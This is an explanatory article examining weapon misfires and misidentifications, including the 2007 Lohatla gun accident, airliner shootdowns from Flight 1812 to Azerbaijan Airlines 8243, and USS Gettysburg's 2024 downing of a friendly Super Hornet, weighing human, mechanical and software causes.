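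Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The guns had an electric mode, in which the barrels moved within boundaries set on a computer, but all eight crews were using manual mode, in which soldiers aimed the gun and then clamped it in position. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others continued to fire. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in less than a second.

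Other reports give different figures for the burst. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports Lekota as saying that the 15 to 20 shots took an eighth of a second. That cannot be right, because a single barrel would have had to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute, well above the combined rate of a Phalanx's six barrels. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds.

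A military board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, investigated, and Lekota announced its findings in January 2008. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a mechanical link had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects the hand-operated drive. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. The same pin had failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended redesigning the guns and having the army retest them before accepting them back into service.

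Engelbrecht reported that the police also blamed a mechanical fault and ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence electronics company, disagreed about the negligence. He said the information available suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which block a gun from turning outside a chosen arc and cut off its power if it starts to. His criticism is compatible with the board's finding, because the broken link could have made the gun turn and the lack of end-stops could have let it turn so far.

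The public could not easily check either point. Shortly before Lekota's announcement, Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reported that the board had finished its report but the ministry had not released it. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition party was still demanding the report's release and asked why the gun's fixed safety pins had not confined its fire.

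The accident was a mechanical failure, possibly made worse by missing physical limits. It did not involve misidentification, since no sensor or software had selected the soldiers as targets. The crew had just resumed firing, so the shots probably began with a human command but went in a direction nobody intended.

Repairs and tests on automatic guns can also be dangerous. In May 1994 the Phalanx on USS Lake Erie fired two rounds in port at Pearl Harbor while sailors were testing its firing circuit. Nobody was hurt, but a Navy investigation found that the crew had not properly carried out the required inspections and had missed the rounds left in the gun.

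### Did a drone attack people by itself in Libya?

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and flies into its target. In 2020 Libya's Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, wrote in its final report in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

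The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not identify any attack in which one had selected its target without an operator, and it did not report that one had killed anybody. Its phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest that people were controlling the attacks. Many news reports nevertheless took the panel's account to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

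Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying so, and it had advertised the drone as having autonomous and manual modes, though "autonomous" may have referred only to navigation.

The evidence for an autonomous attack in Libya is therefore weak. Even if one took place, it would not be a case of misidentification, because Haftar's retreating troops were the intended targets.

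There also appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2024 to 2026 of a drone striking the wrong target because of an error in its automatic target recognition. The lack of confirmed cases is a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because a drone that explodes on its target may leave no record of whether a pilot or the software made the final choice, and the forces that use these drones have little reason to publish their mistakes.

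### The school in Minab

The American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 is a different kind of case, because the dispute is about how people chose the target before launch. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic reportedly supplied the AI model used in Maven, said that a human makes the final decision on strikes. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

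## Why have air defences shot down airliners since 2001?

Surface-to-air missiles brought down four airliners between 2001 and 2024, killing 590 people. As with Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, air traffic controllers knew what each aircraft was, but the people who fired the missiles apparently did not.

The failures were quite different. In 2001 a missile homed in on an airliner far beyond the target it was meant to hit. In 2014 a launcher was apparently working without the radar and command post that normally support it, and in 2020 a launcher showed its operator every aircraft in the wrong direction. Russia has admitted the fourth shootdown but has not properly explained it.

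| Flight | Date and place | Weapon | Deaths | Investigators | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberia Airlines 1812 | 4 October 2001, Black Sea | S-200 | 78 | A committee of former Soviet states | Strong on the missile, weaker on why it changed targets |
| Malaysia Airlines MH17 | 17 July 2014, eastern Ukraine | Buk | 298 | Dutch Safety Board; police from five countries | Strong on the weapon and its origin; nobody has publicly identified the crew |
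| Ukraine International Airlines PS752 | 8 January 2020, near Tehran | Tor-M1 | 176 | Iran; Canada made its own analysis | Iran admits firing; Canada disputes how much it has explained |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | 25 December 2024, hit near Grozny | Russian missiles, reportedly from a Pantsir-S1 | 38 | Kazakhstan | Russia admits responsibility; the reason for firing is unclear |

### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

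On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces in Crimea were firing at target drones in an exercise. A Siberia Airlines Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk was crossing the Black Sea when a long-range S-200 missile exploded close to it. All 78 people aboard died.

An S-200 missile relies on a ground radar to keep a beam on the target, and steers towards the reflection. In the usual reconstruction, another missile had already destroyed the drone, and the S-200 then homed in on the airliner, which was much farther away in roughly the same direction.

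The S-200's radar may help to explain why nobody noticed. It transmits a continuous wave, which gives a target's speed and direction but not its distance, unless the operators add a coded signal. Without that signal, a drone a few dozen kilometres away and an airliner more than 200 kilometres away could look similar.

The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that an S-200 missile had destroyed the aircraft. Ukraine's military at first denied this. The government later paid compensation to the families without accepting legal liability, and Ukrainian courts rejected the airline's claim for damages.

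The exercise in Crimea was supposed to be safe because the airspace would be empty, but the crew were using a weapon that could reach well beyond the area set aside. They were not under attack or short of time, and they did not mistake the airliner for an enemy, since they were not trying to identify it at all.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over the part of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. The aircraft was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. The missile killed 283 passengers and 15 crew, 196 of them Dutch, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*.

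The Dutch Safety Board reported in October 2015 that the warhead of a Buk missile had exploded just above and to the left of the cockpit. It calculated that the missile had come from an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine, but did not investigate who had fired it.

The Joint Investigation Team, made up of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, used photographs, videos and intercepted telephone calls to trace the launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk. It concluded that the launcher had fired from farmland near the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, and then returned to Russia.

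A complete Buk unit has a radar vehicle that searches the whole sky, a command post that builds a picture of the aircraft in the area and assigns targets, and several launchers. The launcher that fired at MH17 was apparently alone. Its crew could find and shoot at a target using the launcher's own radar, but that radar searches only part of the sky at a time and is mainly meant to track targets the command post has already chosen.

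The crew that shot down MH17 would have seen a track with a distance, a height and a speed. They could send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but the launcher's equipment recognised only friendly military replies and could not read an airliner's civil code. It would therefore have shown no friendly reply from either MH17 or a Ukrainian bomber.

MH17 was at 33,000 feet, far above the ground-attack jets and small transports that the separatists had been shooting at, and this should have made the missile crew hesitate. Three days earlier, a missile had hit a Ukrainian An-26 transport at about 21,000 feet. But height alone could not show whether an aircraft was civilian, because Ukraine also had large Il-76 transports that could fly as high as an airliner.

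A mistake is still the most likely explanation. Soon after the crash, an announcement that the separatists had brought down another An-26 appeared on a social media page associated with the separatist commander Igor Girkin. But this was not an account from the launcher's crew, whom investigators have not publicly identified. Without the crew's testimony or a published recording from the launcher, nobody can establish what the crew saw, what they had been told to expect, or who gave the order.

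Dutch judges could convict the men who had helped to obtain and deploy the launcher without knowing this. In November 2022 they sentenced Girkin, Sergei Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko to life imprisonment, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*. All three were absent. The judges thought the crew might well have mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft, but held that this was no excuse, because the separatists had no legal right to shoot down any aircraft.

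In one of two international rulings in 2025, the ICAO Council decided on 12 May that claims by Australia and the Netherlands were "well founded in fact and in law". The case concerned Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which ICAO says requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The UK Government's *MH17* called the decision a historic first. After the loss of Iran Air 655, the Council had only deplored what happened.

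On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for violating the victims' right to life. The court thought that whoever fired had probably believed the target was military. It did not have to identify who fired, because it held Russia responsible for both its own forces and the separatists.

Russia denies any part in the shootdown. Its officials have blamed a Ukrainian fighter and then a Ukrainian Buk. Russia withdrew from the ICAO proceedings in the summer of 2024 and appealed to the International Court of Justice against the Council's decision in September 2025. It also rejected the European judgment. Neither ruling has added much to the public evidence about what happened inside the launcher.

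### Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq and prepared for the United States to strike back. Shortly after 6 a.m., Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport. An Iranian launcher fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard.

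For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile was involved. Iran then led the accident investigation, so a civil agency, the Civil Aviation Organization, had to examine the actions of the country's armed forces. Its *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), published that July, gives a detailed timeline but does not name the weapon. Janes, a defence publisher, notes that the agency had earlier identified it as a Tor-M1 belonging to the Revolutionary Guards. The Tor-M1 is a short-range system that carries its radar, missiles and crew on one tracked vehicle.

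To guard against this kind of accident, the military told civil controllers at about 04:00 Tehran time that no airliner could start its engines without approval from the air defence network. At 05:51 the crew of PS752 asked to start engines. The request reached the Air Defence Coordination Centre just over two minutes later, and the centre approved it about 20 minutes before one of the network's own launchers fired at the aircraft.

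### A picture turned by 107 degrees

A vehicle-mounted radar measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle. Its computer needs the vehicle's heading to convert this into a compass bearing, so the crew must align the system with north whenever they move the vehicle. According to the Iranian report, the crew moved the launcher and misaligned the system, which made every bearing on the display 107 degrees too high. Iran's final report of March 2021 gives the error as 105 degrees.

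If the parked vehicle faces due north but its computer records its heading as 107 degrees, slightly south of east, the bearing and course it displays for any aircraft are 107 degrees too high. An aircraft detected 143 degrees clockwise from the front of the vehicle has a true bearing of 143 degrees, to the south-east, where the airport was. The computer displays it at 250 degrees, a little south of west. PS752's course of 309 degrees would be displayed as 56 degrees, which is 309 plus 107, minus a full circle of 360.

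| | True | On the operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the aircraft from the launcher | 143° (south-east) | 250° (west-south-west) |
| Course of the aircraft | 309° (north-west) | 56° (north-east) |
| Distance, height and speed | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The text of the Iranian report gives the displayed course as 52 degrees, but Janes noticed that a map in the same report gives 56, which is arithmetically correct. Neither this discrepancy nor the one between 105 and 107 makes a practical difference.

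The error rotated the whole air picture around the launcher. An approaching aircraft still appeared to be approaching, at the right speed and height, so the track of PS752 alone would not have revealed the mistake. But the airliner, which was climbing away from Tehran's main airport, seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq, on a night when the launcher's crew had good reason to expect an attack from there.

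The operator could have discovered the error by checking the display against anything whose position he already knew. Earlier departures, for example, would also have appeared far from the airport. His chance of noticing depends on when he began watching the display, which is disputed.

### Forty-five seconds

The Iranian timeline allows an error of three seconds in each direction. Converted to Tehran time, it runs as follows:

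| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft |
| 06:14:21 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:41 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:59 | The missile's proximity fuse goes off near the aircraft |
| 06:15:11 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:15:24 | The launcher loses contact with the second missile, close to the aircraft's path |
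| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The operator had no permission to shoot, because Iranian procedures forbade him to fire if he could not reach the coordination centre and had not received an order. This was a better rule than the one for the isolated Patriot crew in 2003, which let them fire in self-defence at what they took to be an anti-radiation missile. But it still relied on one man to obey it, because nothing in the launcher physically prevented him from firing.

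The operator fired only 20 seconds after his failed message. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said on 11 January that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The later timeline gives him 45 seconds between detection and launch, which is still very little time, and more than half of it passed before he tried to call anyone.

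The misalignment also cannot fully explain the misidentification. The aircraft was following a normal path after take-off, and its height and speed on the display should have been correct. It was transmitting its civil transponder code and broadcasting its position. The Iranian report confirms that these signals were working, but it does not confirm whether the operator had any way to see them.

The radar stayed locked on to the aircraft after the first explosion. The operator saw the track continue and fired again, 30 seconds after the first launch. The system reported the second shot as a failure. The airliner's transponder signals had stopped at the first explosion, so the first missile probably caused the damage.

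By this account, the Tor's crew had not aligned the system properly, so it displayed a false direction for PS752. A person, not the software, then classed the aircraft as a threat and fired. The Civil Aviation Organization argues that the misalignment, the failed message, the misidentification and the unauthorised launch formed a chain of events, and that the aircraft would have been safe if any one of them had not happened.

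### What Canada found missing

Many of the passengers were travelling to Canada, and 63 had booked with Canadian documents. The Canadian government set up its own team to assess Iran's explanation, but the team had no access to the launcher or its crew. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team agrees that the operator probably failed to align the system, or to notice that it was misaligned. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown.

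The Forensic Team's main complaint is that Iran's investigation did not look beyond the operator. The team points out that Iran's final report treats military command as outside its scope and does not cover the quality of the operator's training or supervision. The report also does not describe the steps he took to find out whether the aircraft was civilian.

Canada's Forensic Team argues that his superiors should have noticed the misalignment. Iran's rules required crews to involve their command in telling airliners from enemies. The team therefore infers that the launcher's crew had very probably been in contact with its command about earlier departures. If so, somebody with a correct air picture should have seen that the crew was reporting aircraft in impossible places.

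This argument depends partly on how long the launcher had been operational that night. Iran's final report says the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54 and that it stayed on standby until 06:07. The Forensic Team could not confirm that the move caused the error. It thinks the launcher had probably been operational for about six hours, which would have given the crew and their commanders many chances to notice the error. If Iran is right about the standby period, the operator had been watching a live display for only about seven minutes when PS752 appeared, and may have had no earlier departures to compare it with.

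PS752 was due to leave at 05:15 but left almost an hour late. In Iran's version, the flight would have passed while the launcher was still on standby if it had left on time. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, notes that the investigators did not appear to examine the effect of the delay, or whether the launcher might have endangered the flights due to leave after PS752.

The most serious gap concerns the clearance. The centre that coordinated civil and military traffic had the flight plan and was receiving civil radar data. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian analysis, criticises Iran for not showing whether any of this information reached the launcher or its immediate commanders. If it did not, the rule about starting engines could not protect an airliner, because the launcher's crew would not know which aircraft had permission to fly.

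Canada based much of its reconstruction on what a competent military would normally do, which is not evidence of what the Revolutionary Guards did. Only Iran can supply that evidence. Iran said in its 2020 report that its armed forces had made a similar accident unlikely, but did not describe the measures they took. Outsiders cannot check whether they repaired the link between the coordination centre and the launchers or only disciplined the crew.

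In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison and gave the longest term to the launcher's commander. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine sued Iran at the International Court of Justice the same year.

### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 left Baku for Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, with 67 people aboard. Two missiles damaged it near Grozny, and it crashed across the Caspian Sea, outside Aktau in Kazakhstan. Twenty-nine survived.

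Kazakhstan is leading the inquiry because the aircraft came down there. The Ministry of Transport's preliminary report of February 2025, *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, reconstructs the flight from the recorders. By 07:26 Grozny time the aircraft had lost both its GPS signals. The crew tried twice to land under low cloud using a radio beacon, and tower controllers at times could not see them on radar. At 08:11 the crew gave up and turned for Baku.

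At 08:13:31, as the aircraft climbed through about 3,500 feet, the cockpit recorder picked up a bang. A second bang followed 25 seconds later. By then all three hydraulic systems had lost pressure, and the rudder, elevators and ailerons had stopped moving. The captain reported a bird strike, and a flight attendant told him that two seats had exploded. The pilots kept the aircraft flying for another hour and a quarter by varying engine thrust.

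Investigators found holes in the tail, left wing and left engine, some of them neatly rectangular, and removed many pieces of metal that did not belong to the aircraft. A year after the crash, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport announced in *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия с воздушным судном Embraer 190* (2025) that fragments from a warhead had presumably caused the damage. Its experts could not determine which weapon the fragments came from. They found no sign that the oxygen cylinders had exploded, an early theory.

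In the Kremlin transcript *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025), dated 9 October, Vladimir Putin acknowledges two causes of the crash, a Ukrainian drone in the air at the time and "technical malfunctions" in the Russian air defence system. He says that two missiles did not hit the aircraft directly but exploded perhaps ten metres away, possibly by self-destructing.

Putin's suggestion that the missiles destroyed themselves is hard to believe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, points out that the missiles of the Pantsir-S1, the system it says was involved, are supposed to explode near their target. At 225 knots, the aircraft would also have flown nearly three kilometres between the two bangs. If each bang was a missile, both exploded within metres of a moving aircraft. Guided missiles with working fuses do this, but it would be a remarkable coincidence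 if two missiles that were destroying themselves did.

Putin did not say what had malfunctioned. The fault may have led the crew to mistake the airliner for a drone, or sent missiles towards the airliner instead of the drone they were meant for. The weapon may even have fired when nobody intended it to.

Later statements have not cleared this up. The *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), which Azerbaijan's ministry issued with Russia on 15 April, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" and announces a settlement that includes compensation. The Russian state agency TASS translated the same phrase into English as an "unintentional strike". The first wording could describe a weapon that fired by accident. The second would also fit a crew that deliberately fired at the wrong aircraft, and better identification would help only with that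 kind of error.

A criminal trial might have answered the question, but Russia's Investigative Committee closed its case on the Azerbaijan Airlines crash in December 2025 without holding anyone responsible, according to The Insider, an independent Russian news site. Azerbaijan's foreign minister said the letter announcing the closure had caused serious surprise, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. By July 2026 his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, was describing all questions about the crash as settled, Radio Azattyq's *Лавров* reported.

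Kazakhstan's investigators said in May 2026 that they would continue their investigation despite the settlement, according to Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026). They may still be unable to explain the launch in a final report, because Kazakhstan has the aircraft's recorders and wreckage but Russia has the launcher and its crew.

### Why the airspace was open

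Pilots cannot prove to a missile crew that their airliner is harmless, so the surest protection is to keep it out of range. All four governments had ways to do this but used them too narrowly or too late.

The shootdown during Ukraine's 2001 exercise was the easiest to prevent. The military chose the time, place and weapon, so it could have cleared the airspace within the S-200's range or used a shorter-range missile.

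When MH17 was shot down in July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting only below 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying 1,000 feet above that limit. The restriction protected airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, which cannot reach nearly so high, but not from a Buk. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely, particularly after the loss of the An-26 on 14 July. It also found that 160 airliners had crossed the area on the day of the crash, which shows that many airlines had accepted the same risk. A full closure would have saved everyone aboard, though Ukraine was much less to blame than the people who brought in the launcher and used it.

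Iran had the clearest warning of the four, because it had started the night's exchange of fire and expected an American response. It restricted flights in the west, near the border with Iraq, but kept Tehran's main airport open and relied on its new clearance procedure. Hassan Rezaeifar, who led Iran's accident investigators, reportedly told a victim's husband that the Supreme National Security Council was responsible for not closing the airspace.

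Secrecy might explain why Iran did not close its airspace before attacking the American bases, since the closure would have revealed the plan, but it does not explain why the airspace stayed open in the hours between the attack and the departure of PS752. The US aviation regulator barred American airlines from Iranian airspace more than two hours before the flight took off. Other airlines could also have concluded that the airspace was unsafe, although they knew less about the danger than the Iranian government did.

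The head of Russia's aviation regulator, Dmitry Yadrov, said that Ukrainian drones were attacking Grozny when Flight 8243 arrived. Putin later said that Russia had tracked three drones crossing its border that night. Russia had a procedure for such attacks, an order known as *Kover* ("carpet"). According to FlightGlobal, it allows air defence authorities to require all aircraft except those of the armed forces and rescue services to land at once or leave an area.

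However, the closure order came after the missiles. In the conversations between controllers that Kazakhstan published, the closure, with a radius of 50, starts at "15 minutes", which apparently means 08:15, a minute or two after the first bang. Trend's *Russia's Grozny airport shuts down after strike on Azerbaijani plane* cites media reports that put the closure at 08:17. A regional controller passed the order to Grozny at 08:21:42, when the aircraft had been without hydraulic power for almost eight minutes.

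An earlier order would probably have kept the aircraft away. The crew first called the Grozny tower at about 07:37, more than half an hour before the missiles, and had enough fuel to go elsewhere. They repeatedly reported losing GPS, but nobody turned the aircraft back. The only safety recommendation in Kazakhstan's preliminary report is that aviation authorities and airlines should assess the risk of flying to regions where aircraft lose GPS signals.

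## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on its own carrier's jets in 2024?

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's strike group and used Aegis, as USS Vincennes had in 1988. Unlike an airliner, the jets could answer an encrypted IFF query and report their positions over Link 16, so the ship should have been able to recognise them.

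Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released the 152-page report on 4 December 2025, along with reports on three other accidents during Truman's deployment. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Air Force Times quotes the Gettysburg report at length and gives the most detailed timeline, in GMT, which is three hours behind Yemen time.

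### The evening of 21 December

The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea since late 2023 and had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times. Their attacks had already contributed to one mistake by an ally. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but a technical fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it, Business Insider reports. The same fault could have left the frigate unable to stop a real attack.

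Truman's strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week when it launched its first strikes on Yemen, at around 17:00 GMT on 21 December. Gettysburg had rejoined the group only three days earlier. The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, and the ships spent several hours defending themselves, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. An American official told the defence news site TWZ that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones had been reported in the air (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). The crew therefore had good reason to expect another cruise missile.

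Link 16 failed at about 18:00 and was down until just after 21:00. Meanwhile, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to raise his concerns.

The change was particularly risky because Gettysburg's crew poorly understood the original plan. The ship had taken no part in planning the strikes. Members of the watch team in its combat information centre, the control room, did not know the timing, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The strike group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's briefing on air defence, and the briefing did not reach every unit. CAPSS, an Indian research centre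 on air power, identifies Gettysburg as the ship that held that role, so the ship's own command may not have fully approved the briefing.

### How the jets became "unknown"

Gettysburg's crew had several ways to recognise the defending aircraft when commanders ordered them back to the carrier, but each method was unreliable or unavailable for at least part of the night.

| What could have identified the jets | What went wrong |
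|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF replies (Mode 5) | Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system did not always match replies with tracks from other ships |
| Position reports from the jets over Link 16 | The link had failed repeatedly, and investigators also listed a problem with the position reports |
| The ship's own radar | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed |
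| An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead | Its radar was malfunctioning |
| Planned times and routes for the return | The watch team did not understand the plan |
| Radio messages | Some went unacknowledged |

The three-hour Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the first shot, so it does not explain the mistake by itself, but it may have left the crew unsure which aircraft were still flying. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators also found the link had worked poorly in the preceding weeks and hours.

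The helicopter landing may have contributed more to the error. The crew reduced Gettysburg's radar coverage for the landing and fully restored it only shortly before the ship fired. A gap in coverage can break a track, and the aircraft may then reappear without its old label. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, thinks this happened to the jet that Gettysburg shot down. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that an operator received a valid Mode 5 IFF reply from the jet before the landing. By his account, the ship detected the jet again afterwards and somebody labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's code word for an incoming anti-ship missile. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote months before the report came out. The published findings confirm that the crew reduced the radar coverage, but they don't confirm the earlier IFF reply.

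The watch also changed while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). They would therefore have given too much weight to a missing reply, which is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile even when the system works.

People aboard Gettysburg also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so they had little reason to think an unidentified object approaching the ships was one of their own. Eyer adds that the strike group's alert level required ships to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If he is right, the jets' safety depended on identification that the ship's equipment could not reliably receive or display.

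The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the control-room team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The public accounts do not give the speeds and heights the crew saw, which would be very useful because a jet preparing to land on a carrier normally flies much more slowly than an anti-ship cruise missile. According to the report, as quoted by The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

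### Two missiles, 92 seconds apart

The jet that Gettysburg hit had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw the cruiser launch an SM-2 surface-to-air missile at 23:25 and assumed its target was a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it struck.

The crew of another Super Hornet, which had recently refuelled from the first, saw the explosion. Gettysburg fired at them 92 seconds after its first shot, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025). The pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile and got ready to eject. Both men felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind, then saw the missile explode in the water.

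Accounts differ on why the missile missed. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor in Series of Costly Navy Mishaps* (2025) reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated". CAPSS credits the pilot's manoeuvres. The airmen's testimony is the best evidence of how close the missile came, and it fits The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long. But the airmen could not see what was happening aboard Gettysburg. An SM-2 relies on a radar beam from the ship in the last part of its flight, so the missile could also have flown past if the crew had cut the beam. It therefore remains unclear whether somebody corrected the mistake in time or the jet was lucky.

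Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet. WHRO reports that the ship nearly fired before somebody aboard yelled "abort".

### Five minutes without an order

The strike group's staff first noticed a problem at 23:25, when the group's legal adviser saw "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." At least one display had apparently shown the target as friendly while Gettysburg was attacking.

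The battle watch captain, who represented the strike group's admiral, had the authority to overrule the cruiser but, according to the investigation, gave no order to hold or cease fire for "almost five minutes" after the first report of an engagement. TWZ writes that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Eyer says someone on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough.

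The five minutes were a serious failure, but only an order within the first minute and a half could have prevented the second launch. For the rest of that time, the main danger was to other aircraft, including the third jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded the admiral should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second Super Hornet. The admiral could have done so only if the staff had quickly recognised the first shot as a mistake.

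### What the investigators blamed

Hakimzadeh's team put most of the blame on Gettysburg's captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness", a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options.

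According to the investigators, other people had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. Some of Gettysburg's watch team had been on duty for more than nine hours, and the investigators thought fatigue might have affected their judgement.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of joint training and cohesion across the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships on the East Coast had cut a group exercise from ten days to two. One strike group official complained that they had worked through a list of tasks without time to find out what did not work and try alternatives. Gettysburg and Truman then spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart.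 The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

Senior commanders also had reason to worry about the equipment. Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that let Gettysburg work with other units, including in identification and tracking. Air Force Times reports that the strike group left the repeated IFF failures essentially unaddressed, while TWZ says information about system failures did not properly reach higher command. Both accounts could be true if the staff knew of a general problem but not of that night's faults.

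Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from poor equipment and lack of practice. He was admitting that he misjudged the risk, not that he knowingly accepted it.

Eyer also argues that the Navy had too few cruisers and therefore certified Gettysburg for deployment despite a training performance that would once have counted as a failure. A senior Navy official told reporters that fleet commanders certify only ships that have the necessary crew, training and equipment. The published findings on training make Eyer's criticism plausible, but they do not show that Gettysburg should have failed.

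### How far was the software at fault?

In 2003 the Patriot system had warned its crews of an incoming missile. On Gettysburg, the equipment seems to have failed mainly by not showing that the jets were friendly, and the crew then concluded that they were missiles. The published accounts do not establish who or what changed the jets' label. Aegis can assign identities automatically, so software may also have contributed to that change. The investigators treat both launches as the captain's decisions, so neither was automatic.

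Eyer gives the software a larger share of the blame. He writes that the part of Aegis that processes identification data had arrived on the ship with serious faults, which nobody had disclosed to the crew. Three kinds of message could get stuck in it:

- Mode 5 replies.
- Position reports sent over Link 16.
- Reports from operators who analyse radar emissions. One of them allegedly recognised the jet from its radar and reported this by pressing a button, but the report never got through.

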